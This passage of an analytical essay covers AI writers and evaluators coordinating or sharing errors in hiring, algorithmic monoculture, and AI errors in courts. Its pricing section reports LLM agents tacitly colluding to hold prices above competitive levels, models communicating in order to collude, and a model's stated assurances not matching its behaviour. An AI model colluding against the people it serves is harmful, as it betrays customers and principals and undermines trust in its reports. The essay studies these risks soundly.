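| **Tacit coordination** | Each model predicts the other's choice and acts on the prediction | The answers change when the reward for matching changes, or when the other party behaves differently |
| **Collusion** | Coordination between parties meant to be independent or opposed | The people they serve do worse than they would if the parties acted independently |

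In principle, models could also coordinate through signals hidden in ordinary text.

### When a copy of the writer scores the letter

Suppose one instance of a model writes an accountant's cover letter and another instance scores it 8 out of 10. To find out why, an employer could run many such pairs and vary what each instance is told. The employer would tell half of the writing instances that a person will read the letter, and the other half that a copy of the same model will. The employer would also tell each evaluating instance, at random, that either a person or a copy wrote the letter.

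If the average score is 8 in all four combinations, the explanation is correlated judgment, because what either instance knows about the other makes no difference. If scores rise whenever the evaluator is told that a copy wrote the letter, the evaluator is biased towards that label, as the models in Chae and colleagues' experiment were. If scores rise whenever the writer expects a copy to read the letter, the writer is adapting to its reader, as applicants do with human recruiters. Coordination would produce an interaction effect, an extra rise in scores when both instances know about each other.

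Even this would be collusion only if it hurt the employer. To check, the employer could repeat the test with weak candidates. Suppose a weak candidate's letter normally scores 4, but scores 7 when both instances know about each other. The employer would then be interviewing people its evaluator would otherwise have rejected.

The existing evidence fits correlated judgment best. In a study by Laurito and colleagues, five models judging product descriptions chose other models' text over human text almost as often as they chose their own. Coordination between copies of one model would not explain this preference for other models' text.

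### Matching answers on purpose

Models can coordinate when they have a reason to. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) asked 16 models 12 open-ended questions, such as to name a colour or a city. Some instances only had to give a valid answer. Some were promised a reward for matching another model's answer, and others for giving a different one. The researchers asked each model every question 50 times under each condition, and 301 Americans answered the same questions. The table shows how often two people, or two copies of the same model, gave the same answer.

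| | People | Copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for matching or differing | 14% | 58% |
| Reward for matching | 31% | 72% |
| Reward for differing | 4% | 27% |

The 58% reflects correlated judgment, since those instances had no reason to think about anyone else. The changes to 72% and 27% reflect tacit coordination. When models were asked for any positive number, only 5.8% of their answers were 1, but this rose to 78.8% when they were offered a reward for matching, presumably because 1 is the obvious choice for a match.

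Copies of a model were much worse than people at giving different answers. Gemma 3 27B matched itself 92–93% of the time in all three conditions, so it barely responded to the rewards. Two different models also matched more often than two people did, averaging 36% without a reward.

Ballestero and colleagues also varied whether a model was told that it faced an identical copy or a person. This changed what the models wrote in their reasoning but had little effect on their answers. This result is some evidence against the idea that models treat their copies as special partners, at least in simple games. But the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at predicting what a copy would do.

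### How many opinions is a panel worth?

An employer worried about one model's preferences might average the scores of several. How much this helps depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. Suppose each of n evaluators makes errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of r. The variance of their average error is then

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

With independent errors it would be σ²/n. The panel is therefore only as precise as a smaller number of independent evaluators:

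effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For four evaluators, the effective number is 4 if r is 0, 2.5 if r is 0.2, and 1.6 if r is 0.5. Adding evaluators never raises the effective number above 1/r, so with a correlation of 0.5 even a hundred evaluators are worth less than two independent ones.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one followed from the other, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The corresponding figure for human annotators was 5.8. A majority vote of the models was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. When all nine models agreed, they were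 wrong 9% of the time.

More capable models don't necessarily make more independent errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers to a prompt. Five small open models, each used with two prompt styles, served as ten evaluators. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent evaluators. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right far more often (91–93% of the time), but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to only 1.4 independent evaluators.

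The effective number measures independence, but an employer also needs accuracy. A few good evaluators that make similar mistakes can outperform a more varied panel that includes weaker ones. A mixed panel of eleven strong and weak models was equivalent to 3.8 independent evaluators, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models alone.

### Agreement is not the same as shared error

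It is tempting to use the correlation between evaluators' scores as r, but good evaluators agree because they are both right. Suppose each score is the candidate's true quality plus an error, and that quality and error vary equally. The correlation between two evaluators' scores is then

(1 + r) / 2

Even if the evaluators' errors are independent, their scores still have a correlation of 0.5. Putting 0.5 into the formula would give the equivalent of 1.6 independent evaluators instead of the actual 4. The high agreement among AI reviewers of conference papers therefore doesn't by itself show how many independent opinions they provide.

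Measuring r requires some independent knowledge of the right answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice questions, where the right answer is known. On one public leaderboard of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among three wrong options would give 33%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

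Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions. There was no answer key, so they treated the difference from a human rating as the model's error. For typical pairs of models from different companies, these errors had a correlation of about 0.65. But the human ratings also contain mistakes. If a person underrates a good résumé, every model that rates it correctly seems to make the same error. If human and model errors were equally large and all independent, this alone would produce a correlation of 0.5. The models probably share some errors about résumés, but 0.65 could be well above the true correlation.

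### Why two firms can lose by sharing a better algorithm

Shared errors also matter in algorithmic monoculture, where many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. If different employers use the same evaluator, an unusual flaw could affect all of them at once. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that sharing an algorithm can make firms worse off even when nothing unusual happens and the algorithm is more accurate than their own recruiters.

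In their model, two firms each want to hire one person. A random draw decides who goes first, and each firm hires its highest-ranked available candidate. In an invented example, three candidates are worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. Each firm's own recruiter ranks them correctly 50% of the time and randomly otherwise. An algorithm available to both firms ranks them correctly 53% of the time and randomly otherwise. If both firms use it, they get the same ranking. The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires.

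| | Rival uses its own recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm uses its own recruiter** | 63.5 | 63.1 |
| **Firm uses the algorithm** | 64.7 | 63.3 |

A firm hires better people on average with the algorithm, whatever its rival does. So both firms adopt it and get 63.3, although they would have got 63.5 if both had kept their recruiters.

The firm that hires second bears the loss. With a shared ranking, it has to take the algorithm's second choice, who is worth 50 on average. With its own recruiter, its hire is worth 52.1 on average, because the recruiter judges the candidates independently and may notice the best one if the first firm missed them. The algorithm improves the first hire by 1.5 points but makes the second 2.1 points worse.

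Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that for any level of recruiter accuracy, some more accurate algorithm creates this trap, provided two conditions hold. First, when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, a ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. Second, a firm that hires second must do better when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking. Both conditions are plausible, but not every more accurate algorithm makes firms worse off. In the example, the trap exists only if the algorithm is right between about 52.6% and 54.2% of the time, and at 55% both firms gain by sharing it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) put a limit on the possible loss in this kind of model and found it fairly modest.

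### Many employers and many applicants

The loss can be larger with more employers. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) studies a market where many firms fill a fixed number of jobs and each applicant takes the best offer she gets. A firm makes an offer to anyone who scores above a cutoff. When all firms share one algorithm, an applicant has a single score, so one error decides her result everywhere. When firms evaluate her independently and with equal accuracy, she needs only one score above the cutoff to get an offer.

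Because each applicant has many chances, firms have to raise the cutoff to avoid making too many offers. A weak applicant then needs extreme luck to get an offer, while a strong one needs much less. As the number of firms grows, they hire almost only the best applicants, as long as very large errors are rare enough.

Ballestero and colleagues give an example with two firms, where half of the applicants are highly productive and there are jobs for half of the applicants. Each firm's evaluator can read either CVs or cover letters, which are equally informative. If both evaluators read the same document, 69% of the people hired are highly productive. If one reads CVs and the other reads letters, 73% are. Employers would benefit if their evaluators used different evidence, but copies of one model are bad at choosing differently, as the experiment with colours and cities showed.

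Applicants benefit in some ways when employers share an algorithm. In Peng and Garg's model, everyone hired under a shared algorithm gets their first choice of employer, because an applicant who impresses one firm impresses them all. Applicants also have less reason to send many applications, since each firm would evaluate them the same way. This reduces the disadvantage for people who can't apply widely. The model assumes that all firms want the same people, so it doesn't account for applicants who suit one employer unusually well.

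Kim and colleagues tested these predictions in simulated markets with real résumés and job descriptions. When all firms used the same model, they were less likely to hire the applicants whom human raters considered best, but applicants got jobs they liked more. Sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chance of getting a job, compared with a sevenfold increase when firms chose at random.

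Employers did best when each used one of the latest models from five companies. These models shared more errors than randomly chosen ones, but their greater accuracy mattered more.

### Rejected by everyone

A shared evaluator could also reject the same person everywhere. In another of Kim and colleagues' simulations, 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the firms had chosen at random, 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% received none.

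This comparison exaggerates the problem, because some of those applicants were probably unsuitable. If every firm ranked applicants perfectly, they would all interview the same 25%, and the other 75% would get none. The useful comparison is with evaluators that are equally accurate but make independent errors.

Real hiring data show a similar pattern. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, analysed 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used the same vendor, pymetrics, between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games, and a machine learning model compared their play with that of the employer's existing staff. These weren't language models. Most positions had their own model, but 42 models served more than one company.

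Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% received a negative recommendation for all ten. Each application had about a 42% chance of a negative recommendation, so if the decisions had been independent, about one applicant in 6,000 would have received ten negative recommendations. Part of the excess may reflect real differences between applicants, and part may come from the vendor reusing an applicant's game results for up to 330 days, so that one bad session could count against the applicant many times. Bommasani and colleagues also calculated that every applicant would have received at least one positive recommendation if they had applied for all 1,746 positions.

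Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that exclusion is a weak objection to sharing an algorithm. If the number of jobs is fixed, sharing an algorithm changes who goes without one but not how many people do, as in Peng and Garg's model. An applicant whom one firm ranks second may be the next firm's first choice. This answers the objection well for jobs, but less well for interviews or having a person read one's application, because a shared evaluator can concentrate those benefits on fewer people. Hedden and Raghavan consider those benefits small for someone who never gets a job.

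They take the loss of independent information more seriously, but a vendor could average the scores of many different algorithms, which might work as well as having each firm use its own. They doubt this is always practical, and the error correlations above suggest that a combination of language models would contain fewer independent opinions than models.

Sharing an evaluator also lets an applicant who learns what it rewards use the same trick at every firm. If firms use different evaluators, a trick that works on one may fail on others, but becoming better at the job would still impress many of them. Hedden and Raghavan point out that applicants may try to game different evaluators too, by concentrating on one firm. But writer models make it easy to adapt a letter to known preferences, so a single widely used evaluator is probably a more attractive target.

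### Pricing experiments

The best evidence that models can coordinate without communicating comes from pricing experiments. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) describes an experiment in which two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. After each round, each agent could see both prices and its own firm's sales and profit. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and they didn't mention cooperation or reveal that the competitor was also a model.

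Each product cost 1 to make. The competitive price, at which neither firm could gain by changing its price alone, was 1.47, and a single owner of both firms would have charged 1.92. The agents consistently settled above the competitive price. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, and the average price in the last 50 rounds was 1.79.

High prices alone don't prove coordination, because each agent might price high regardless of what the other does. Fish and colleagues therefore tested whether the agents responded to each other. In runs where the instructions emphasised profit, an agent raised its price by about 0.10 for every extra 1.00 its competitor had charged in the previous round. Agents also charged less when their competitor's instructions encouraged lower prices. Both results suggest tacit coordination.

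The researchers also looked at the plans that agents wrote for themselves between rounds. When they replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, its next price rose by 0.039 on average. A sentence about undercutting the competitor lowered it by 0.038. Expectations about the other firm therefore influenced prices, but these effects are small compared with the gap between competitive and actual prices. An agent's price also followed its own previous price much more closely than its competitor's. A shared habit of caution may explain a good part of the result.

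Small changes in the instructions mattered too. Agents charged less when told that undercutting the competitor usually sells more. In a similar experiment with auctions, two bidding agents each kept 11.5% of an item's value as profit when told that low bids cost less, but only 0.6% when told that high bids win more often.

Fish and colleagues call this algorithmic collusion, which they define broadly as any case where learning algorithms produce prices above the competitive level without anyone designing them to. The result also fits the narrower definition to the extent that the agents coordinated, because customers lose and the firms are supposed to compete. The merchants need not have intended this. When the researchers asked ChatGPT in 2024 whether it would lead a seller into a cartel, it said no, so such an assurance is little evidence of how a model will behave.

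Later work suggests that this coordination is fragile. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that prices were 22% above the competitive level with two agents and 36% with three, but only 11% with four and 3% with five. Giving two agents different data reduced the excess from 22% to 7%. Pairing a language model with an older type of learning algorithm prevented lasting coordination. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) found that high prices also depend on how firms deploy their agents, so a regulator can't predict high prices from the prompt and model alone.

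### Is scoring an application like setting a price?

The pricing agents met 300 times, saw each other's choices, and both earned more when prices stayed high. If one cut its price, the other could respond in the next round. A cover letter, by contrast, normally gets one score. The writer model doesn't see the score, the evaluator has no record of earlier letters, and neither gains anything if the applicant gets the job. Rewards and punishments can't sustain coordination under these conditions.

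Automatic application tools come closer to coordinating with employers' evaluators, because they send many letters and could learn which ones lead to interviews. But if only the applicant's tool adapts, it is learning to exploit the evaluator, not to coordinate with it. For the two to coordinate, the evaluator would also have to adapt in a way that rewarded the tool. This could happen by accident if an employer trained its evaluator on past successful applications, many of which the tool had written.

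The experiments on matching answers are a closer comparison, since they needed no repetition. A writer model might predict what a copy of itself would rate highly, just as the models predicted that a copy would choose the number 1. But those models were promised a reward for matching, while an employer asks its evaluator to find good candidates. The pricing results show that models can coordinate tacitly, but they are weak evidence that this happens in hiring.

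### Bargaining for opposite sides

Bargaining differs from pricing and hiring because one side's gain is usually the other's loss. Suppose a buyer would pay up to 100 for a used laptop and the seller would accept as little as 60. If two copies of a model, one representing each side, always settle on 80, they may have learned that splitting the difference is fair. A tougher agent might have got the buyer a lower price, but the seller would then have done worse, so settling on 80 isn't evidence that the copies are colluding against the people they represent.

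A sale that one side should have refused would be more worrying. If the buyer would pay no more than 60 and the seller needs at least 70, there should be no deal. Two agents that both favour agreement might still settle on 65, which leaves both people worse off. Even this could be correlated judgment, since each agent might give way to a human negotiator just as readily. To test for coordination, researchers would have to compare copies of one model with pairs of different models and with human opponents.

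Ballestero and colleagues report that a 2025 bargaining study by Imas and colleagues found AI-mediated negotiations no more alike than human ones. One likely reason is that buyers and sellers give their agents different goals and limits, whereas copies of a model behave most alike when they receive the same input.

Researchers could run such comparisons in Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), an open-source simulated market where agents act for both consumers and businesses. The agents search for each other, ask questions, sometimes negotiate, and complete transactions. The consumers and businesses are invented, and the simulation measures how much they gain and how open the agents are to manipulation. In a simulated market, researchers can check whether a deal was good for the person an agent represented, which is hard to do from the text of a negotiation.

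Agents that can talk freely may behave worse than those that only see prices. Fish and colleagues cite an Andon Labs experiment in which models could communicate by means other than prices and did so to collude. Negotiating agents communicate by design, so people aren't protected by the lack of a message channel that limited the pricing agents.

### One provider on both sides

The same provider may run the model that writes an application and the model that scores it. An estate agent who acts for both buyer and seller faces a similar conflict of interest. Suppose the buyer would pay up to £320,000 for a house and the seller would accept £290,000. An agent who knows both figures can't use either to help one client without betraying the other. The agent, meanwhile, mainly wants a deal, whether or not it is a good one for either client. On a 2% commission, raising the price by £10,000 earns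 the agent only £200 more, while losing the sale costs about £6,000.

Two instances of a model are less compromised in one respect than an estate agent who acts for both sides. The agent remembers what each client said, but the instance that scores an applicant's letter has no access to the conversation in which she told the other instance she was desperate for work. The provider may store both conversations, though, and could end this separation by giving its products access to each other's data.

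The provider earns money when applicants write more letters and again when employers need software to read them, so it has little financial reason to reduce the volume. It could make its writing tool more attractive by training its evaluator to favour the tool's style. The two instances would still show only correlated judgment in the employer's test, because neither would need information about the other. People at the company would have made the decision that harmed the employer. No experiment on the models alone could detect that motive, although a comparison with other providers' evaluators might reveal the favouritism.

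An employer can avoid this conflict by choosing a provider that few applicants use, but the judgments it gets may not be any more independent. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, leading models from different providers had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for models that all came from Google.

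## Court filings and rulings

A brief (a party's written argument to the judge) relies on earlier decisions that anyone can look up. The other side gains by exposing a false claim, and the judge can fine the lawyer who made it. In hiring, nobody reads an applicant's letter hoping to expose a false claim, and an employer who rejects an applicant seldom finds out whether that was a mistake. If the checks in court work, AI on both ends should do less harm there than in hiring.

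These checks should work best against false claims that are quick to verify. Anyone with a legal database can find out within a minute or two that a case doesn't exist. A wrong description of a real case is harder to catch, because somebody has to read the case. The checks also don't reduce the volume of lawsuits, since a court can't ignore one just because the complaint took ten minutes to write.

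If a judge used a model biased toward AI-written arguments, the losing side might never know whether that bias affected the ruling, because it couldn't see how the judge would have ruled on a plainer brief. Someone who wrote their own brief against an opponent who used a model would be most at risk.

### Invented citations

Models sometimes invent court decisions, with plausible names and reference numbers. Damien Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. It generally leaves out mere allegations. By 23 November 2026 it had 2,334 cases, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). About two thirds come from the United States, judging by an October count from the legal software company Vaquill (2026).

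The number of new cases seems to be falling. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first eight weeks of the fourth. He mainly credits better models and tools, and told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered."

Part of the latest drop is probably due to a delay in recording cases. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, but only 117 of its cases date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were older decisions. The counts for recent quarters will probably rise too. The fall from the first quarter to the third is less likely to be due to this delay, though late additions could shrink it.

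The database also can't show how many invented citations went unnoticed. Specialist legal research tools that look up real documents before answering still hallucinated 17–33% of the time in a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

Errors may also become harder to spot. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a dispute over legal fees in Delaware, Leiske v. Kidd. In January 2026 the defendants told the court that the plaintiffs' brief contained made-up quotations and legal claims. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted revising the brief with AI without checking it, and filed a correction the next day. The corrected brief dropped the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. The defendants noticed these too, but they had to compare the brief with the text of the decisions, which takes much longer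 than finding out that a case doesn't exist.

### When both sides make the same mistake

Opposing lawyers are a weaker check on AI errors if they rely on AI too. In Withers v. City of Aberdeen, a contract dispute, lawyers for both parties filed briefs that cited nonexistent cases. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi raised the matter "on its own initiative", according to its *Order to Show Cause* (2025). ABA Journal's *Federal judge removes 4 plaintiffs and defense attorneys over AI errors* reports that Judge Sharion Aycock disqualified lawyers on both sides in June 2026, in what she called "an unusual scenario".

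Shared research tools can let more invented citations through. Suppose the opposing lawyer and the judge's staff each miss one invented citation in five. If their mistakes are independent, 4% of invented citations (0.2 × 0.2) get past both. But if both rely on the same tool, and it wrongly confirms one invented case in five, 20% get through. This is another example of correlated errors, and here it would be an interaction effect.

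Withers is a single case, and the judge caught the errors. The lawyers also might not have checked each other's citations any more carefully without AI.

### Shahid v. Esaam

A judge in a Georgia divorce case issued a ruling without noticing that it contained invented citations. Sufyan Esaam had divorced Nimat Shahid in 2022 after informing her only through a published notice, which courts allow when a spouse can't be found. She had moved to Texas, and in October 2023 she asked the court to reopen the case, arguing that he hadn't tried hard enough to find her.

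The Georgia Court of Appeals set out what happened next in its opinion of 30 June 2025, by Judge Watkins in *Shahid v. Esaam*:

1. Esaam's lawyer, Diana Lynch, filed a response that cited seven cases, none of which appear to exist.
2. The trial court refused to reopen the divorce. Its order relied on two of the seven.
3. Shahid appealed and pointed out that the two cases were fictitious.
4. Lynch's brief in the appeal didn't answer this point. Of its 15 citations, seven were to nonexistent cases and four were to real cases that had nothing to do with the argument. One of the invented cases supported a request that Shahid pay her legal fees.

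The order "purports to have been prepared by" Lynch. American trial judges often have the winning side draft the order they sign, so the same lawyer probably wrote both the argument and the ruling that accepted it. The appeal judges suspected that Lynch's filings came from generative AI, but made no finding about who or what had put the invented cases into the order. Nothing in the opinion suggests that the trial judge used AI.

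The case is therefore not a known example of AI use by both sender and recipient, but it shows that a human recipient is no safeguard if they approve the text without checking it. Courts have had this weakness for as long as lawyers have drafted orders for judges, but it matters more when a draft may contain fictitious cases that no one deliberately invented.

The appeal court cancelled the order, told the trial court to hold a new hearing, and fined Lynch $2,500, the most it could impose. Shahid hadn't provided a transcript of the original hearing. Without one, an appeal court normally presumes that the trial court followed the law, but the two invented cases were enough to overturn that presumption.

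So the opponent's check worked, but only after an appeal that the court could have declined to hear. A litigant who couldn't afford to appeal would have been left with the faulty order. Some lawsuits have no active opponent. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026) points to companies that sue large numbers of people over debts and count on winning by default when defendants never respond. In those cases, only the court is likely to notice a false claim.

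### More lawsuits without lawyers

The safeguards offer the least protection against a high volume of filings, and the number of people who sue without a lawyer has risen sharply. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) studied more than 4.5 million US federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share with at least one self-represented party stayed near 11% from 2005 to 2022 and reached 16.8% in the fiscal year ending September 2025. The number of such cases rose from an average of about 23,200 a year to 41,490. The number of cases in which everyone had a lawyer did not fall, so most of the new litigants are probably people who would not otherwise have sued, not people who replaced a lawyer with a chatbot.

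The increase was largest in civil rights, consumer credit and other cases where the main task is to write a clear account of what happened. There was almost no increase in patent and securities cases, which need expert knowledge for much longer. That is what one would expect if AI had made writing easier, but it doesn't prove that AI caused the increase.

Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, looked for stronger evidence by comparing these cases with prisoners' petitions in the same 89 court districts. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as a change in a court's procedures, should cancel out. Relative to prisoners' petitions, self-representation in other cases rose by 6.6 percentage points between 2022 and 2025, or 5.7 after adjusting for an earlier trend. All three work for a company that publishes tests of legal AI,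 but the court data are public.

Prisoners are an imperfect comparison group because about 90% of them already represent themselves, so their share has little room to rise. About three quarters of the relative increase came in 2025, so anything else that changed that year for people outside prison could have contributed to it.

Georgetown Law proposes two such causes. One is household debt, since people who fall behind on their bills get sued and can't afford a lawyer. But that should produce more self-represented defendants, and Shah and Levy found slightly fewer. Nearly all of the growth came from self-represented plaintiffs, whose numbers rose from about 19,700 a year to 39,200. The self-represented share was also stable through the recession after 2008 in Zhang and colleagues' data, although Georgetown Law reads Shah and Levy's figures as showing a rise in those years.

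The other proposed cause is that federal agencies began enforcing consumer and civil rights law less in 2025, which left people to sue for themselves. This fits the kinds of case and the large increase that year. But it can't explain how the increase began, because the share had already risen from 11.4% to 14.5% in the 2024 fiscal year. AI is probably a major cause of the growth, but not necessarily the only one.

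There is also direct evidence of AI in the documents. Shah and Levy ran 1,600 complaints through Pangram's detection software. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019–2022, 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. Georgetown Law objects that such detectors are unreliable and that nobody had tested this one on legal text. The 800 older complaints do test it for false alarms, but not for how much AI text it misses. The sample also includes, and probably overrepresents, complaints by lawyers, so it can't give the rate of AI use among people without lawyers.

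### Longer cases, or just more of them?

There is less evidence about the length of filings than about their number. *The Surge of Pro Se Plaintiffs* (2026) describes "longer complaints, more motions", and filings that looked professional but were legally unsound. This account is one former employee's impression from a single Minneapolis law firm that represents defendants.

Shah and Levy counted docket entries, which record each filing, order and hearing in a case, but did not measure length. Cases with a self-represented party had 16.9 entries in their first six months before ChatGPT and 23.3 by the spring of 2025, an increase of 38%. Cases in which everyone had a lawyer went from 18.2 to 22.5, or 23%. The number of self-represented cases also grew, so their total entries per court rose by 158%.

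Shah and Levy worry about an arms race, in which each side files more because the other does. In their data, both groups of cases became busier at the same time, which could equally mean that everyone finds it easier to write. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing which parties used AI and whether their opponents then filed more than they otherwise would have.

Cases take about as long as they did before. The courts have evidently handled the extra work so far, although the figures don't show whether judges now spend less time on each document.

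### What people without lawyers gain

Someone who can't afford a lawyer may have a good claim but not know how to write it down. A model can explain which law applies and turn an angry account into a document that a court will accept. Even people who lose get a hearing, which many value in itself. Shah and Levy report outcomes for self-represented cases that ended within six months, and these give little sign that the new claims are worse than the old ones.

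| Outcome | Before ChatGPT | After |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed by the judge | about 60% | 63% |
| Settled | about 20% | 23% |
| Lost | 19% | 13% |
| Won | under 1% | under 1% |

Because the percentages held steady while the number of cases doubled, more people got something. Quick settlements rose from roughly 390 to over 900 per quarter. Some defendants may have paid only to avoid the expense of a lawsuit, so not every settlement is a sign of a good claim, but the increase is still the strongest evidence of a real gain in access.

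*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) scored self-represented complaints for signs of AI, such as even sentence lengths and words that models overuse, and flagged those above a threshold. The flagged complaints had a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words, against 4.4 for the rest. People who hadn't appeared in the sample before filed 79% of the flagged complaints and 70% of the others, so the growth in filings doesn't come only from a few persistent litigants. Judges dismissed 61.1% of the flagged complaints and 53.6% of the others, and the flagged ones won no more often.

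A model may have made weak claims look stronger without improving them. People with weaker claims or less experience may also have been more likely to use a model. The comparison can't separate these explanations, and its results on winning are based on only 47 flagged cases. Either way, more citations didn't make a complaint more likely to succeed. A judge who once took a well-cited complaint as a sign of a serious case can no longer do so, much as employers can no longer rely on tailored cover letters.

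The benefits may not go mainly to the poorest. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs who had their court fees waived fell from 42% to 36% after ChatGPT's release.

### When the judge's office uses AI

Two federal judges withdrew faulty rulings in July 2025. Julien Neals, in New Jersey, had refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit in an opinion that contained false quotations and misreported the outcomes of earlier cases. Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, had blocked a state law on diversity programmes in an order that named people who weren't involved in the case. In letters to Senator Charles Grassley that October, Neals wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT, and Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool. Both said the drafts had gone out before the usual review.

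Lawyers in the two cases found the errors within weeks, so lawyers can catch errors in rulings as well as in their opponents' filings. Pointing them out is awkward, though, because a lawyer has to tell a judge that the ruling is wrong and may appear before that judge again. The errors came from the court's side alone, and neither judge blamed AI text in the parties' briefs.

Shah and Levy write that federal judges may not use AI at all to draft opinions. The interim guidance of July 2025 was looser. The head of the federal courts' administrative office told Grassley that it allowed courts to use AI and set their own policies, warned against delegating core functions such as deciding cases to it, and instructed users to verify AI output. Guidance for judges in England and Wales, updated in October 2025, accepts AI for tasks such as summarising long texts but advises against using it for legal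 research.

A summary can leave out hedges and minor arguments that a case depends on, even though it may seem safer than a draft ruling. The parties would have trouble noticing these omissions because they don't normally see the summaries a judge reads.

In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, which runs private alternatives to court, introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued entirely in writing. Both parties must agree to use it. The system first summarises each side's claims and lets the parties correct the summary, then analyses the evidence and drafts a decision. A human arbitrator reviews the draft and issues the final award.

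Letting the parties correct the summary helps protect against the losses that occur when one model condenses another's text. But courts can overturn an arbitrator's award only on narrow grounds, which usually don't include ordinary legal mistakes. Shahid got a new hearing because an appeal court could review the order. In arbitration, much more depends on how carefully the human arbitrator reads the draft.

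### How models decide cases

Eric Posner and Shivam Saran's *Judge AI* (2025) compared GPT-4o with 31 US federal judges, reusing an earlier experiment in which the judges decided an appeal by a man convicted of war crimes. The experiment independently varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether precedent favoured him. The judges' decisions depended on sympathy but not detectably on precedent. GPT-4o's decisions followed precedent and were largely unaffected by the defendant's character, and instructing it to behave more like a human judge made little difference.

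In a follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 a case about which state's law should apply to a car accident. GPT-5 reached the legally correct answer every time, while the 61 federal judges who had decided the same case did so 52% of the time.

Whether this makes GPT-5 a better judge depends partly on what judges should do. People who want similar cases to end the same way will prefer it, but those who think judges should soften a harsh rule may not. Each experiment used a single invented dispute with clear facts, whereas real judges often have to decide whom to believe.

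A model that follows precedent closely would also be more vulnerable to a false one than a judge who is moved mainly by the people in a case, since that judge may rule the same way whatever the brief cites. If the model can't look up the citations, it might follow an invented case as closely as a real one. Neither experiment tested this, because the materials included all the precedents.

Posner and Saran also didn't vary who had written the arguments, so we can't tell from their results whether a model judge favours AI-written briefs. To find out, researchers could take pairs of real opposing briefs and have a model rewrite one, the other or both, without adding new arguments or authorities. Human judges and models would then decide every version. If rewriting one side's brief changed the winner more often with a model as judge than with a person, that would be an interaction effect, and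 the party who wrote without AI would be at a disadvantage.

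## Ways to make the channel informative again

A judge can fine a lawyer for citing an invented case. Employers and funders rarely have a comparable penalty for a misleading letter or proposal, so they have looked for other ways to make submissions informative. Some limit how much each person can send, and some ask for things a model can't easily supply. Others ban AI writing and try to detect it, or stop using prose to choose between applicants. Better instructions or a panel of models may reduce an evaluator's bias towards AI text, but neither can restore information that a letter no longer contains.

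### Limits on sending

A message that takes no effort to write can still be informative if each person can send only a few. Suppose an applicant values an interview at 100 with her first-choice employer, 60 with her second and 20 with her third. If an employer believes it is her first choice, her chance of an interview there rises by 10 percentage points. If she can make this claim as often as she likes, she makes it to all three, for an expected gain of 10 + 6 + 2 = 18. Every other applicant does the same, and employers learn to ignore the claim.

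Now suppose a job board gives each applicant one token to mark a single application as her first choice. Using it on the third employer would gain her 2, but she would give up the 10 she could have had from the first. Employers can believe the token because she can't use it twice, even though using it takes only one click. If 100 people apply to an employer that can interview 10, and 20 of them really want the job, choosing at random gives it two keen candidates on average. If all 20 use their tokens there, the employer can fill every interview with a keen candidate.

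In 2006, the American Economic Association introduced a scheme like this that let each economist entering the job market signal special interest to two employers. Such signals are better evidence of interest than of ability. They also reflect how applicants rate their own chances, because few people would use a signal on an employer they thought would never hire them.

A cap on submissions works in a similar way. A researcher with ten ideas and room for six has to drop the four she thinks are weakest, so the funder benefits from her judgment. But the cap only helps if it forces people to drop something. Since September 2025, NIH has accepted at most six applications a year from each researcher. NIH's *Apply Responsibly* explains that some researchers were submitting unusually large numbers, possibly with AI. CITI Program, which trains researchers in ethics and compliance, reports that some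 had submitted more than 40.
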